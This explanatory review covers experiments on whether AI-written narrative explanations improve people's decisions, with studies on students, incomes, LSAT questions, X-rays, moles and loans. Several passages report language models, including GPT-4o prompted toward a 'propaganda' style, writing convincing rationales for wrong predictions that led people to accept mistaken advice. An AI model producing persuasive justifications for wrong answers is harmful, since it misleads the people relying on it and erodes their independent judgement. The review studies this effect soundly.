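If people follow the AI to save effort, designers can try to make them think before they see its advice. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures with 199 crowd workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Its explanation listed how much each possible substitute would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

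Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. The others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for advice.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
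| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people who worked without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the same measures also made people follow correct advice less often. A hospital or bank would therefore benefit from these measures mainly where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

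The researchers report that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants who trusted the AI more and preferred using it tended to do worse when it was wrong. However, the average difference in preference between immediate advice and cognitive forcing was small (3.78 against 3.62 on a five-point scale) and not statistically significant. Participants found cognitive forcing significantly more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought made significantly more fully correct replacements with cognitive forcing, but others did not.

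This experiment used feature-based explanations, so it doesn't show whether waiting or deciding first protects people from a persuasive narrative. In the trial with 63 surgeons and physicians, written explanations increased the weight clinicians gave the AI's advice, even though they had all committed to an answer before seeing it. The trial can't show whether they would have followed the AI even more if they had seen its advice first, because no group did.

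### Narratives that argue against the prediction

Suh and colleagues propose that language models should act as devil's advocates instead of turning importance scores into agreeable prose. They suggest instructing a model to point out uncertainty, offer competing interpretations, look for bias and describe small changes to the case that would reverse the prediction. For Lena, such a narrative might read: "The model rates failing as only slightly more likely than passing. Her absences raised the predicted risk of failing, but the model has no information about why she missed school."

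A language model needs more than SHAP values to describe changes that would reverse a prediction. Someone has to run the predicting model again with those changes and give the language model the result. Otherwise, the objections may be as unfounded as the reassurance they replace. Suh and colleagues also suggest making the language model's word choice more random to get more varied explanations, but variety alone doesn't give a reader anything to check.

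Their article is a position paper, and they say the instructions still need testing. They cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate in a group discussion of an AI's recommendations. Participants found it useful for deciding how far to trust the AI, but their opinion doesn't show that their decisions improved.

Si and colleagues tested a related idea with narratives by showing one group two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Compared with the ordinary explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Because the ordinary explanation was right for 78% of the claims, showing both sides reduced overall accuracy by about six points (0.78 × 14 − 0.22 × 21). With changes of that size, it would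 improve overall accuracy only if the ordinary explanation were right less than 60% of the time.

The two-sided group also saw no overall verdict from ChatGPT. Some of the drop in over-reliance may therefore have come from withholding the verdict, which can be done without adding a second narrative.

The texts were often a poor basis for choosing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The supporting text repeated this, the opposing text ranked him fifth, and readers had no source to check which rank was right. In their comments, participants most often said they had chosen the side that seemed more convincing.

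## Whether narratives improve decisions over a prediction alone

Adding a narrative to a prediction can change how often people follow correct advice, how often they follow incorrect advice, or both. The three views imply different combinations of these effects.

| View | Right advice | Wrong advice | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives fix an unreadable format | People follow it more | People follow it less | Rises |
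| Narratives mainly persuade | People follow it more | People follow it more | May rise, fall or stay the same |
| The benefit depends on checking | People follow it more if the text helps them check | People follow it less if the text helps them check | Rises only where the text helps them check |

Accuracy can stay the same whether people ignore the narratives or follow more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, so accuracy alone can't show which happened.

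### Forecasts about students and incomes

Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online, 40 for each of eight conditions. Half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course. The other half judged whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000, which the researchers adjusted to $108,000 for inflation.

Every participant saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. For each task, one group saw nothing more, and three groups also saw GPT-4o's rationale. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 more. They rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they had been right.

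The researchers varied the rationales by changing only the last instruction in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o for an explanation in the neutral version, a persuasive style in the mildly persuasive version, and a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the extreme version. They kept only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts, so every group received the same advice.

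One case was a 28-year-old executive with a university degree, about $32,000 in capital gains and a 28-hour working week. GPT-4o predicted that she had a high income. Her short hours were the main reason to doubt this, and all three rationales, even the neutral one, explained them away. The neutral text cited the bonuses and stock options that executives often receive, the mildly persuasive text suggested that she might have a high hourly wage, and the extreme text described her hours as a strategic choice.

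The researchers registered three hypotheses before the experiment and explored other patterns afterwards.

| Outcome | Status | What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Preregistered | Lower with persuasive narratives | No significant difference between displays (p = .44) |
| Reliance | Preregistered | Higher with more persuasive narratives | Significant difference between displays (p = .03), but no steady rise with persuasiveness |
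| Confidence calibration | Preregistered | Worse with persuasive narratives | No evidence of a substantial difference |
| Reliance when the AI was right or wrong | Exploratory | – | Much of the increase came from wrong predictions |
| Response time | Exploratory | – | Much longer with extreme narratives |
| Share of people more accurate than the AI | Exploratory | – | 30% with the prediction alone, and 31%, 23% and 24% with neutral, mild and extreme narratives; not significant |

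People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral narratives than with the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive narratives was not statistically significant, and reliance seemed to decline with the extreme ones. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people found the extreme narratives unconvincing. One called any doubt about a student "a baseless attack", which may have struck readers as absurd.

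The choice of display had a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 3% of its variation after allowing for the difference between the two tasks. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

Under the accuracy formula, people can follow the AI more often without making better decisions. GPT-4o was right about 68% of the time on the student records. If narratives made people follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 6.4 points more often (invented numbers), overall reliance would rise by about 4 points. Accuracy would barely change, because the gain from following right predictions (0.68 × 3) would almost equal the loss from following wrong ones (0.32 × 6.4).

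The real changes may not have cancelled out exactly. Marusich and colleagues report that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. If both rates had risen by five points, accuracy would have risen by almost two points for students and slightly more for incomes, where GPT-4o was right about 74% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed gains of that size, because with 80 people per display making 20 decisions each, chance alone can produce a difference of about three points between two groups. The non-significant difference makes a large benefit unlikely, but it does not prove that narratives and bare predictions lead to equally accurate decisions.

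The response times are also hard to interpret. They varied widely among people who saw persuasive narratives, and a slow answer could mean that someone was weighing the argument carefully, rereading it or puzzling over its tone. The extra time did not measurably improve accuracy.

Marusich and colleagues describe their accuracy result as consistent with earlier findings on feature importance, including the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues and the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. No participants in the Marusich experiment saw importance scores, so this comparison is across studies. None worked without AI either, so the experiment didn't measure how much the predictions themselves helped.

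GPT-4o wrote the rationales in March 2025, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the researchers finished collecting data. The researchers also gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and scored the tone and persuasiveness of the answers with automatic tools (reported in an appendix). The scores differed in size between models, but the pattern across the three prompts was broadly similar. The researchers therefore don't expect newer narratives to change the results much. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not show the newer texts to anyone, and a text with the same automatic score may still contain better arguments.

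The increase in reliance fits the persuasion view, although on that view the more persuasive texts should also have a larger effect. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy fits the checking view equally well. Participants could already see all the facts in the table, and no explanation could confirm whether a student had passed.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested narratives on two tasks in which a reader can work out the right answer with enough effort. One was Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which shapes in a three-by-three grid follow hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The other was a set of logic questions from the LSAT. The researchers paid the participants, university students with backgrounds in science and engineering, for each correct answer.

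In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and finally after seeing an explanation. For some puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the prediction and a written rationale. For others, an image model supplied the prediction, with a heatmap as the explanation.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
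|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made students more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. In 206 cases, a student had at first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong in these cases, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so in this small sample explanations did not make them worse at dealing with the AI's mistakes.

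The second study compared different displays by having 100 students, 20 per group, each solve ten puzzles, with the AI right on six. The third study did the same with LSAT questions, 80 students and predictions from ChatGPT-5. Because the questions had more than two options, Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, which is how often students chose the correct answer when the AI's prediction was wrong.

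| Shown to students | Puzzles: accuracy | Followed right predictions | Error recovery | LSAT: accuracy | Followed right predictions | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 53.5% | – | – | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | – | – | – | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
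| With a heatmap | 55.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
| With the probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they read an explanation and from 37.5% when they saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. Compared with students who saw the probabilities, those who read explanations followed more of the AI's right predictions, which raised their accuracy by about 5 points (0.6 × 8.4), but they recovered from fewer errors, which lowered it by about 8.5 points (0.4 × 21.3). Overall, they were 3.5 points less accurate.

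In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from an AI's errors. They softened this conclusion in a revision later in 2026, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the revision, they report p = .055 for the difference between 16.2% and 37.5%, just above the usual .05 threshold, and no statistically significant differences in reliance or recovery on the puzzles. They also report that no display significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone.

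The more cautious reading is right. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong predictions (20 students with four each), so the two recovery rates amount to 13 and 30 successes. The groups also saw predictions from different models. Claude made them for students who read explanations, the image model made them for students who saw probabilities, and students who saw the prediction alone got some from each. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Some groups may therefore have had mistakes that were easier to spot.

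The comparison between explanations and probabilities also doesn't show whether narratives are better or worse than no explanation. Students who read explanations were 3.5 points more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The puzzles therefore provide no good evidence that narratives raised or lowered accuracy.

The LSAT results are very different. Students scored 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations, compared with 48.5% with the prediction alone and 60% for the AI itself. The study had no group without AI, but students who scored 48.5% with the AI's predictions were unlikely to have reached 72.5% without them, so this was probably complementary performance. With explanations, students followed right predictions more often and also answered correctly more often when the prediction was wrong, a combination that persuasion alone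 would not produce.

Bansal and colleagues had found no such gain on the LSAT when they added short explanations to the AI's answer and confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused those human-written explanations for their expert condition, where students scored only seven points higher than with the prediction alone. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped much more, perhaps because it was prompted to write one or two sentences on every answer choice, summarizing the choice and relating it to the argument. Students could compare these comments with the question, including the comment on the correct choice when the AI had picked another.

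The two-sided narratives that Si and colleagues tested also helped readers when an answer was wrong, but made them accept fewer right answers. The LSAT students did not accept fewer right answers, possibly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, while Si's readers had no source to consult.

The LSAT gain may have other causes. ChatGPT-5 may have written clearer texts than the people who prepared the expert ones. The researchers required good English but did not test it, so some students may have used the explanations to understand the questions. With 20 students per group and only ten questions, the true effect could also be much smaller than 24 points. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery on the LSAT, which is probably a copying error, since the two measures differ. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but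 someone needs to repeat the study with more questions.

The probabilities had looked promising on the puzzles but did not help on the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so students had little warning of these errors.

Cohen and colleagues argued in the first version that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. The first study supports this for confidence, which rose without any gain in accuracy. The comparison studies give it less support, because the display with the highest ratings also had the highest accuracy on both tasks. Students rated the probabilities highest for understanding, clarity and trust on the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5's explanations highest on the LSAT.

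### Screening proposals for a health challenge

Students in an experiment have little at stake beyond a small payment. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. There, 228 volunteers and staff, both experts and non-experts, screened 48 of the proposals it had received for improving access to healthcare and decided which should go on to the next round.

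GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Each screener was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone (which the researchers call black-box advice), or the recommendation with GPT-4's rationale.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who worked alone. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, which a screener could settle from facts, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When it recommended failing one on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they could read the rationale.

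In the mouse-movement records for the objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objections were more likely to overrule them, especially when they had a rationale to read. Looking into the AI's reasons may have led them to overrule it, or they may have already disagreed and spent more time looking for grounds to reject its recommendation. The clicks therefore don't prove that reading the rationale carefully improved anyone's judgement.

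A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that across 3,002 screenings, screeners who had AI recommendations, with or without narratives, made better decisions than those working alone. Those who read narratives complied with the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendations, but their decisions were no better. The paper also reports signs that narratives led people to reject more proposals that were unconventional but promising.

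The most recent version seems less favourable to narratives. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright's (2026) report for a technology magazine, its conclusion is that recommendations alone improved decision quality but recommendations with narratives did not. Narratives made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject, including advice that an expert panel considered wrong. The two versions differ on whether people with narratives did better than people without AI, but in both, adding narratives to recommendations did not improve decisions.

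Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on the consultancy's blog, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, and happened to agree 54% of the time when they saw no advice. If the figures are right, the recommendation itself had most of the influence. The narratives changed overall agreement very little and mainly affected which recommendations people followed.

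This shift towards rejection can do harm even if it improves accuracy. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 40 of 100 proposals, and the experts would agree about 28 of them. If narratives raise the share of these recommendations that screeners follow by ten percentage points, screeners will reject 2.8 more weak proposals and 1.2 more promising ones. Accuracy improves by 1.6 percentage points. But a weak proposal that passes can still be rejected in a later round, while a rejected proposal is not reconsidered. If losing a promising proposal is three times as bad as passing a weak one, the narratives do more harm than good, because 3 × 1.2 is greater than 2.8.

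A decision counted as "right" if it matched the view of the panel, which had four members according to Okoone. Nobody knows yet which proposals would have improved anyone's health, so a narrative that led screeners away from the panel's view could occasionally have led them to a better choice, though nothing in the results suggests this happened often.

### Dog breeds with heatmaps and text

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with the help of an AI. Participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps in one condition and the same kind of heatmap with a narrative by GPT-4o in the other. The experiment therefore measures what a narrative adds to a prediction that already has a feature-importance explanation, rather than to a prediction alone.

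The narratives made people more confident, especially when the AI was right, but did not improve overall accuracy. People were also more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when they came with a narrative. The persuasion view predicts this pattern.

The heatmap condition is not necessarily equivalent to a bare prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM made almost no difference to accuracy on dog breeds, but that was a different experiment, and a narrative may work differently beside a heatmap. For example, a sentence about the shape of a dog's ears may seem more credible if the heatmap highlights its head, even if many breeds have similar ears.

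### Which view the results favour

The readable-format view, that people mainly need reasons they can read, has the least support. If it were right, plain prose should have helped with decisions about students, incomes and health proposals, but it had no measurable benefit. But these experiments test the view only indirectly. The narratives in the first three were rationales, not translations of importance scores, so they don't show whether a person who struggles with a SHAP chart would do better with the same scores in prose.

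The persuasion view fits most of the results. In the forecasting, screening and dog-breed experiments, narratives made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, including some of its mistakes, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The persuasion view can't explain the LSAT result, where people who read the explanations became better at rejecting wrong answers.

The checking view can explain both patterns. LSAT students could compare each comment with the question, but nobody could look up whether a student in the records had passed. The screening experiment also fits this view, because rationales increased compliance only on subjective criteria, where screeners had no facts that could decide the answer.

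Explanations did not clearly help with the visual puzzles, even though a student can test a proposed rule against the grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into shapes and positions takes extra effort. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this: people over-relied less when a route was drawn on the maze than when the same route was written out.

The results therefore suggest that narratives improve decisions when readers can check them, and probably only persuade when readers can't. This is tentative, because the main positive result comes from 20 students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations, and the judgement that LSAT answers are easier to check than the puzzles was made after the results were known. A stronger test would give one group ChatGPT-5's comments on every LSAT option and another group only its comment on the option it chose. If checking is what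 helps, the first group should recover from more of the AI's errors.

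## Whether narratives do better than feature importance in direct comparison

The fairest way to compare narratives with feature-importance scores is to give similar people similar cases and equally good predictions, then show some of them a narrative and the others the scores. The most informative experiments of this kind use medical images, so the scores appear as heatmaps rather than charts.

### Text, heatmaps or both on chest X-rays

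Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with an AI's help. The researchers mainly looked for people who had learned to read such images but were not radiologists, so that participants would know enough to question the AI but could still benefit from it.

Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a heatmap, the prediction with a text explanation, and the prediction with both. The displays came in random order. For every X-ray, the AI predicted one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged it definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time. The same image classifier made all the predictions, but the researchers told participants that each display belonged to a different AI so that their opinion of one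 would not carry over to the next. The top fifth of participants earned double pay.

The texts were rationales written by a language model attached to the classifier and trained on hospital reports. They described the evidence for a finding, including its location, size and certainty. The model ran only after the classifier had chosen a finding, so it generated rationales for wrong findings as well as right ones. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

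Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap. The AI always named a finding as present, so the only possible mistake on these X-rays was to accept a finding that wasn't there, and the gaps in accuracy are also gaps in over-reliance. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only the text and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

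The extra agreement made little difference to overall accuracy because the gains and losses roughly cancelled. If text raised over-reliance by six points, the extra agreement with wrong predictions would lower overall accuracy by 1.8 points (0.3 × 6). The other 1.7 points of the 3.5-point rise in agreement would come from right predictions and would raise accuracy by the same amount.

Because every wrong prediction was a false alarm, the experiment can't show whether a reassuring text would lead doctors to overlook disease that the AI had missed.

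### Good explanations for bad advice

Three experienced radiologists decided whether each of the AI's findings was present and rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7. An explanation can score well even when the advice is wrong. For example, a text may accurately describe a hazy patch in the lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of the ratings, which gave four combinations of correct or incorrect advice with a higher- or lower-rated explanation.

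| AI's advice | Explanation | Kayser and colleagues' name | What it does for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | Supports the right decision |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | Gives a reason to reject a finding that is present |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | Gives a reason to accept a finding that is absent |
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | Exposes the mistake |

Participants were generally more accurate with convincing and revealing explanations than with confusing and misleading ones. This pattern was weaker for text than for displays with a heatmap, because people tended to accept the advice that came with a text even when the text was poor. This tendency helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and people who saw only text were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than people who saw both. It did harm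 when the advice was wrong but the explanation was good, and people who read the text agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than people who saw no explanation.

The combined display did best when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice came with a poor one.

| Display | Accuracy where explanation quality matched the advice |
|---|---|
| Text | 76.5% |
| Prediction alone | 77.3% |
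| Heatmap | 79.1% |
| Text and heatmap | 83.6% |

Kayser and colleagues report the percentage for text and the differences between the displays, and the other three percentages were calculated from these. All four are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays. The advantage of the combined display remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but some of their other results did not.

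Their explanation is that participants combined the visual and verbal evidence to judge whether the AI was right. Participants may have done so by comparing the two. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, a reader has reason to doubt the AI before making her own diagnosis. If both point to the same place, she knows what to look for and where, whereas a reader with only the text has to search for the evidence and one with only the heatmap has to guess what the highlighted area is supposed to show. This would fit the view that explanations help when people can check them, but the experiment did not record what participants compared.

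A hospital could not expect 83.6% accuracy, because doctors can't choose to see only the explanations whose quality matches the advice. When the two did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combined display by 3.9, although the second result fell just short of significance (p = .06). An X-ray can also have a good text and a poor heatmap, so the matching cases weren't the same for every display.

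How often the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice depends on the AI. The researchers selected X-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally common. They note that wrong advice usually comes with less accurate explanations, so an ordinary sample of X-rays might contain more matches and make the combined display more useful. A better language model could have the opposite effect if it described every X-ray accurately but still sometimes justified the wrong diagnosis, because more of the wrong advice would then come with a good explanation.

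Adding text to a heatmap did not increase over-reliance in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both were about one point more accurate than people who saw only the heatmap (7.3 − 6.2). In Naiseh and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, however, people accepted more wrong answers when a narrative accompanied the heatmap. The results may differ because doctors and medical students know enough anatomy to check a text against an X-ray, while most people know too little about dog breeds to check one against a photograph. But the two experiments also used different language models and images.

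Research with dermatologists gives some further support for combined displays. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes explanations that pair text with marked regions of the image. The 2.8-point gain is for the whole explanation, so the text may have contributed much of it or very little.

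Participants in the X-ray experiment preferred text alone, although other displays protected them better from the AI's mistakes. When they ranked the four displays from 1 (best) to 4, text averaged 1.85, the combined display 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and heatmaps 3.11. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with texts, although the predictions were equally accurate. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with a text and 43.1 with both.

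### Members of the public judging moles

In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the participants had much less knowledge to check an explanation against. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was always right on ten of them and wrong on two. (Xu and colleagues also tested physicians, on a harder task.)

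Participants judged each image both with and without the AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four displays, all of which showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, another also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third also saw similar images with the label that the AI had predicted. The last group also read rationales that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote for the other model's predictions.

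People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Shown with the image | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

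Text produced the largest overall gain, but the displays rank in the same order in all three columns, so the more a display helped people when the AI was right, the more it harmed them when the AI was wrong. Every display lowered people's accuracy on wrong predictions by roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as it raised their accuracy on right ones. The four displays seem to exert the same influence at different strengths, rather than help people judge in different ways.

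A wrong prediction would lower accuracy more than a right one raises it because people working alone are usually right. Suppose they are right about 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is. The AI can then correct at most 30 mistakes on 100 images where it is right, but it can spoil 70 correct answers on 100 images where it is wrong.

Because there were only two possible answers, the figures also show how reliance changed. Compared with the prediction alone, text made people follow right predictions 4.8 percentage points more often and wrong ones 6.5 points more often. Their reliance was therefore 1.7 points less selective, even though their accuracy was higher.

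When the prediction was wrong, text did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = .035). The overall advantage of text is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 5.3 to 10.1 points with text and 2.3 to 7.3 points with the prediction alone, and these intervals overlap enough that chance could explain the difference.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed melanomas, although a missed melanoma can kill. The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms. Across all four displays, people became about 11 points more accurate on ordinary moles. Half the images showed melanomas and the average gain was about six points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

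The texts rarely described features that weren't there, and more often applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI had labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma. The text supported this by pointing out that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. A person with no training was unlikely to know that a benign mole could also look irregular.

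Poor texts persuaded people too. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did better with text than with heatmaps or similar images, much as Kayser's doctors and students had. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so they were less likely to notice their mistakes by feeling unsure.

All these figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Zewe describes the same pattern in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the published study, and adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong prediction hurts people more than a right one helps them, and that people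 improved overall because the AI was very good.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The preprint's figures make it possible to estimate how good the AI has to be. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the average change for people who read the text is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65 points

This matches the reported gain of 7.7 points. The same sum gives 4.7 points for the prediction alone and 5.4 for heatmaps, both within 0.1 points of the reported figures.

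The calculation also works for other mixtures of right and wrong predictions. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, text beats the prediction alone when its extra gain on right predictions exceeds its extra loss on wrong ones:

4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. The break-even point against heatmaps is about 60%. These figures are simple arithmetic projections, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

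| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Prediction alone | With a heatmap | With text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +8.3 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% (as tested) | +4.7 | +5.4 | +7.7 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.9 |

At the break-even point, people are about 1.3 points less accurate with either text or the prediction alone than they are without any AI. The AI helps people only when its own accuracy is above about 61% with text, or about 63% without. On these averages, text loses its lead only when the AI is so inaccurate that people would do better without it.

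That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that is right 83% of the time overall may do much worse on a rare type of mole or on photographs taken in bad light. People with those images would be better off without the AI, and a text explanation would make them follow it more.

The projection assumes that people would react to each prediction the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, but they might grow more cautious if they noticed frequent mistakes. The losses are also uncertain because each person saw only two wrong predictions, which gives at most about 310 decisions per display. The true break-even point could easily be several points higher or lower.

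Still, the table helps to explain why text raised overall accuracy in one experiment and not in the other. Kayser's AI was right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the figures from the public would put text only one point ahead of heatmaps and 1.4 points ahead of the prediction alone. Kayser and colleagues collected 1,700 decisions per display, too few to detect such a difference reliably. The doctors and students differed from the public and had a different task, so the figures may not apply to them. But the results may still be consistent, since text made people follow more wrong advice than heatmaps did in both experiments.

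### Loan applications and other tables of data

SHAP charts are most common with tabular data, but few experiments compare them with narratives and measure decision accuracy. Martens and colleagues measured only how often people agreed with the model about loan applicants, and in the trial with 63 surgeons and physicians, participants never saw the text without SHAP.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer, although it doesn't isolate SHAP either. It reports the loan experiment that Suh and colleagues describe. The 306 participants each judged ten applications using 11 facts about each applicant, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction.

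A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP. The other four showed how a feature generally affects predictions, which minimal changes to the application would reverse the prediction, what the model would predict for an edited application, and which path through a decision tree led to the result.

Two more groups got the same five explanations from a rule-based chat assistant by choosing questions from a menu. In one of these groups, the assistant also steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose among the five explanation methods and put the results into its own words.

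| Shown with the application | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Rule-based assistant | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Rule-based assistant that raises people's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

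Relative AI reliance is how often people switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, and relative self-reliance is how often they kept a right first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Relative self-reliance fell sharply with every kind of explanation, and it was significantly lower with the language-model assistant than with the dashboard. When people who talked to the assistant had a right first answer and got wrong advice, they gave up their answer almost nine times out of ten.

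Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059), and all five did worse than the AI's own 70%. The language-model group took nearly twice as long as the dashboard group. It was also two points less accurate, but that gap could easily be due to chance. With about 61 people per group and this much variation between them, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference of three points would require about 190 people per group.

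He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. One result seems to support this. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their decisions, and these matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well in the language-model group than in the other groups with explanations. But this measures whether people relied on the same features as the model, and someone can understand a model while weighing the features differently.

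Trust does not explain the over-reliance. Suh and colleagues say the language-model assistant increased trust, but He and colleagues found no significant increase on any of their three trust scales compared with showing the prediction alone. The groups with the dashboard and the rule-based assistants did rate the system as more understandable and predictable.

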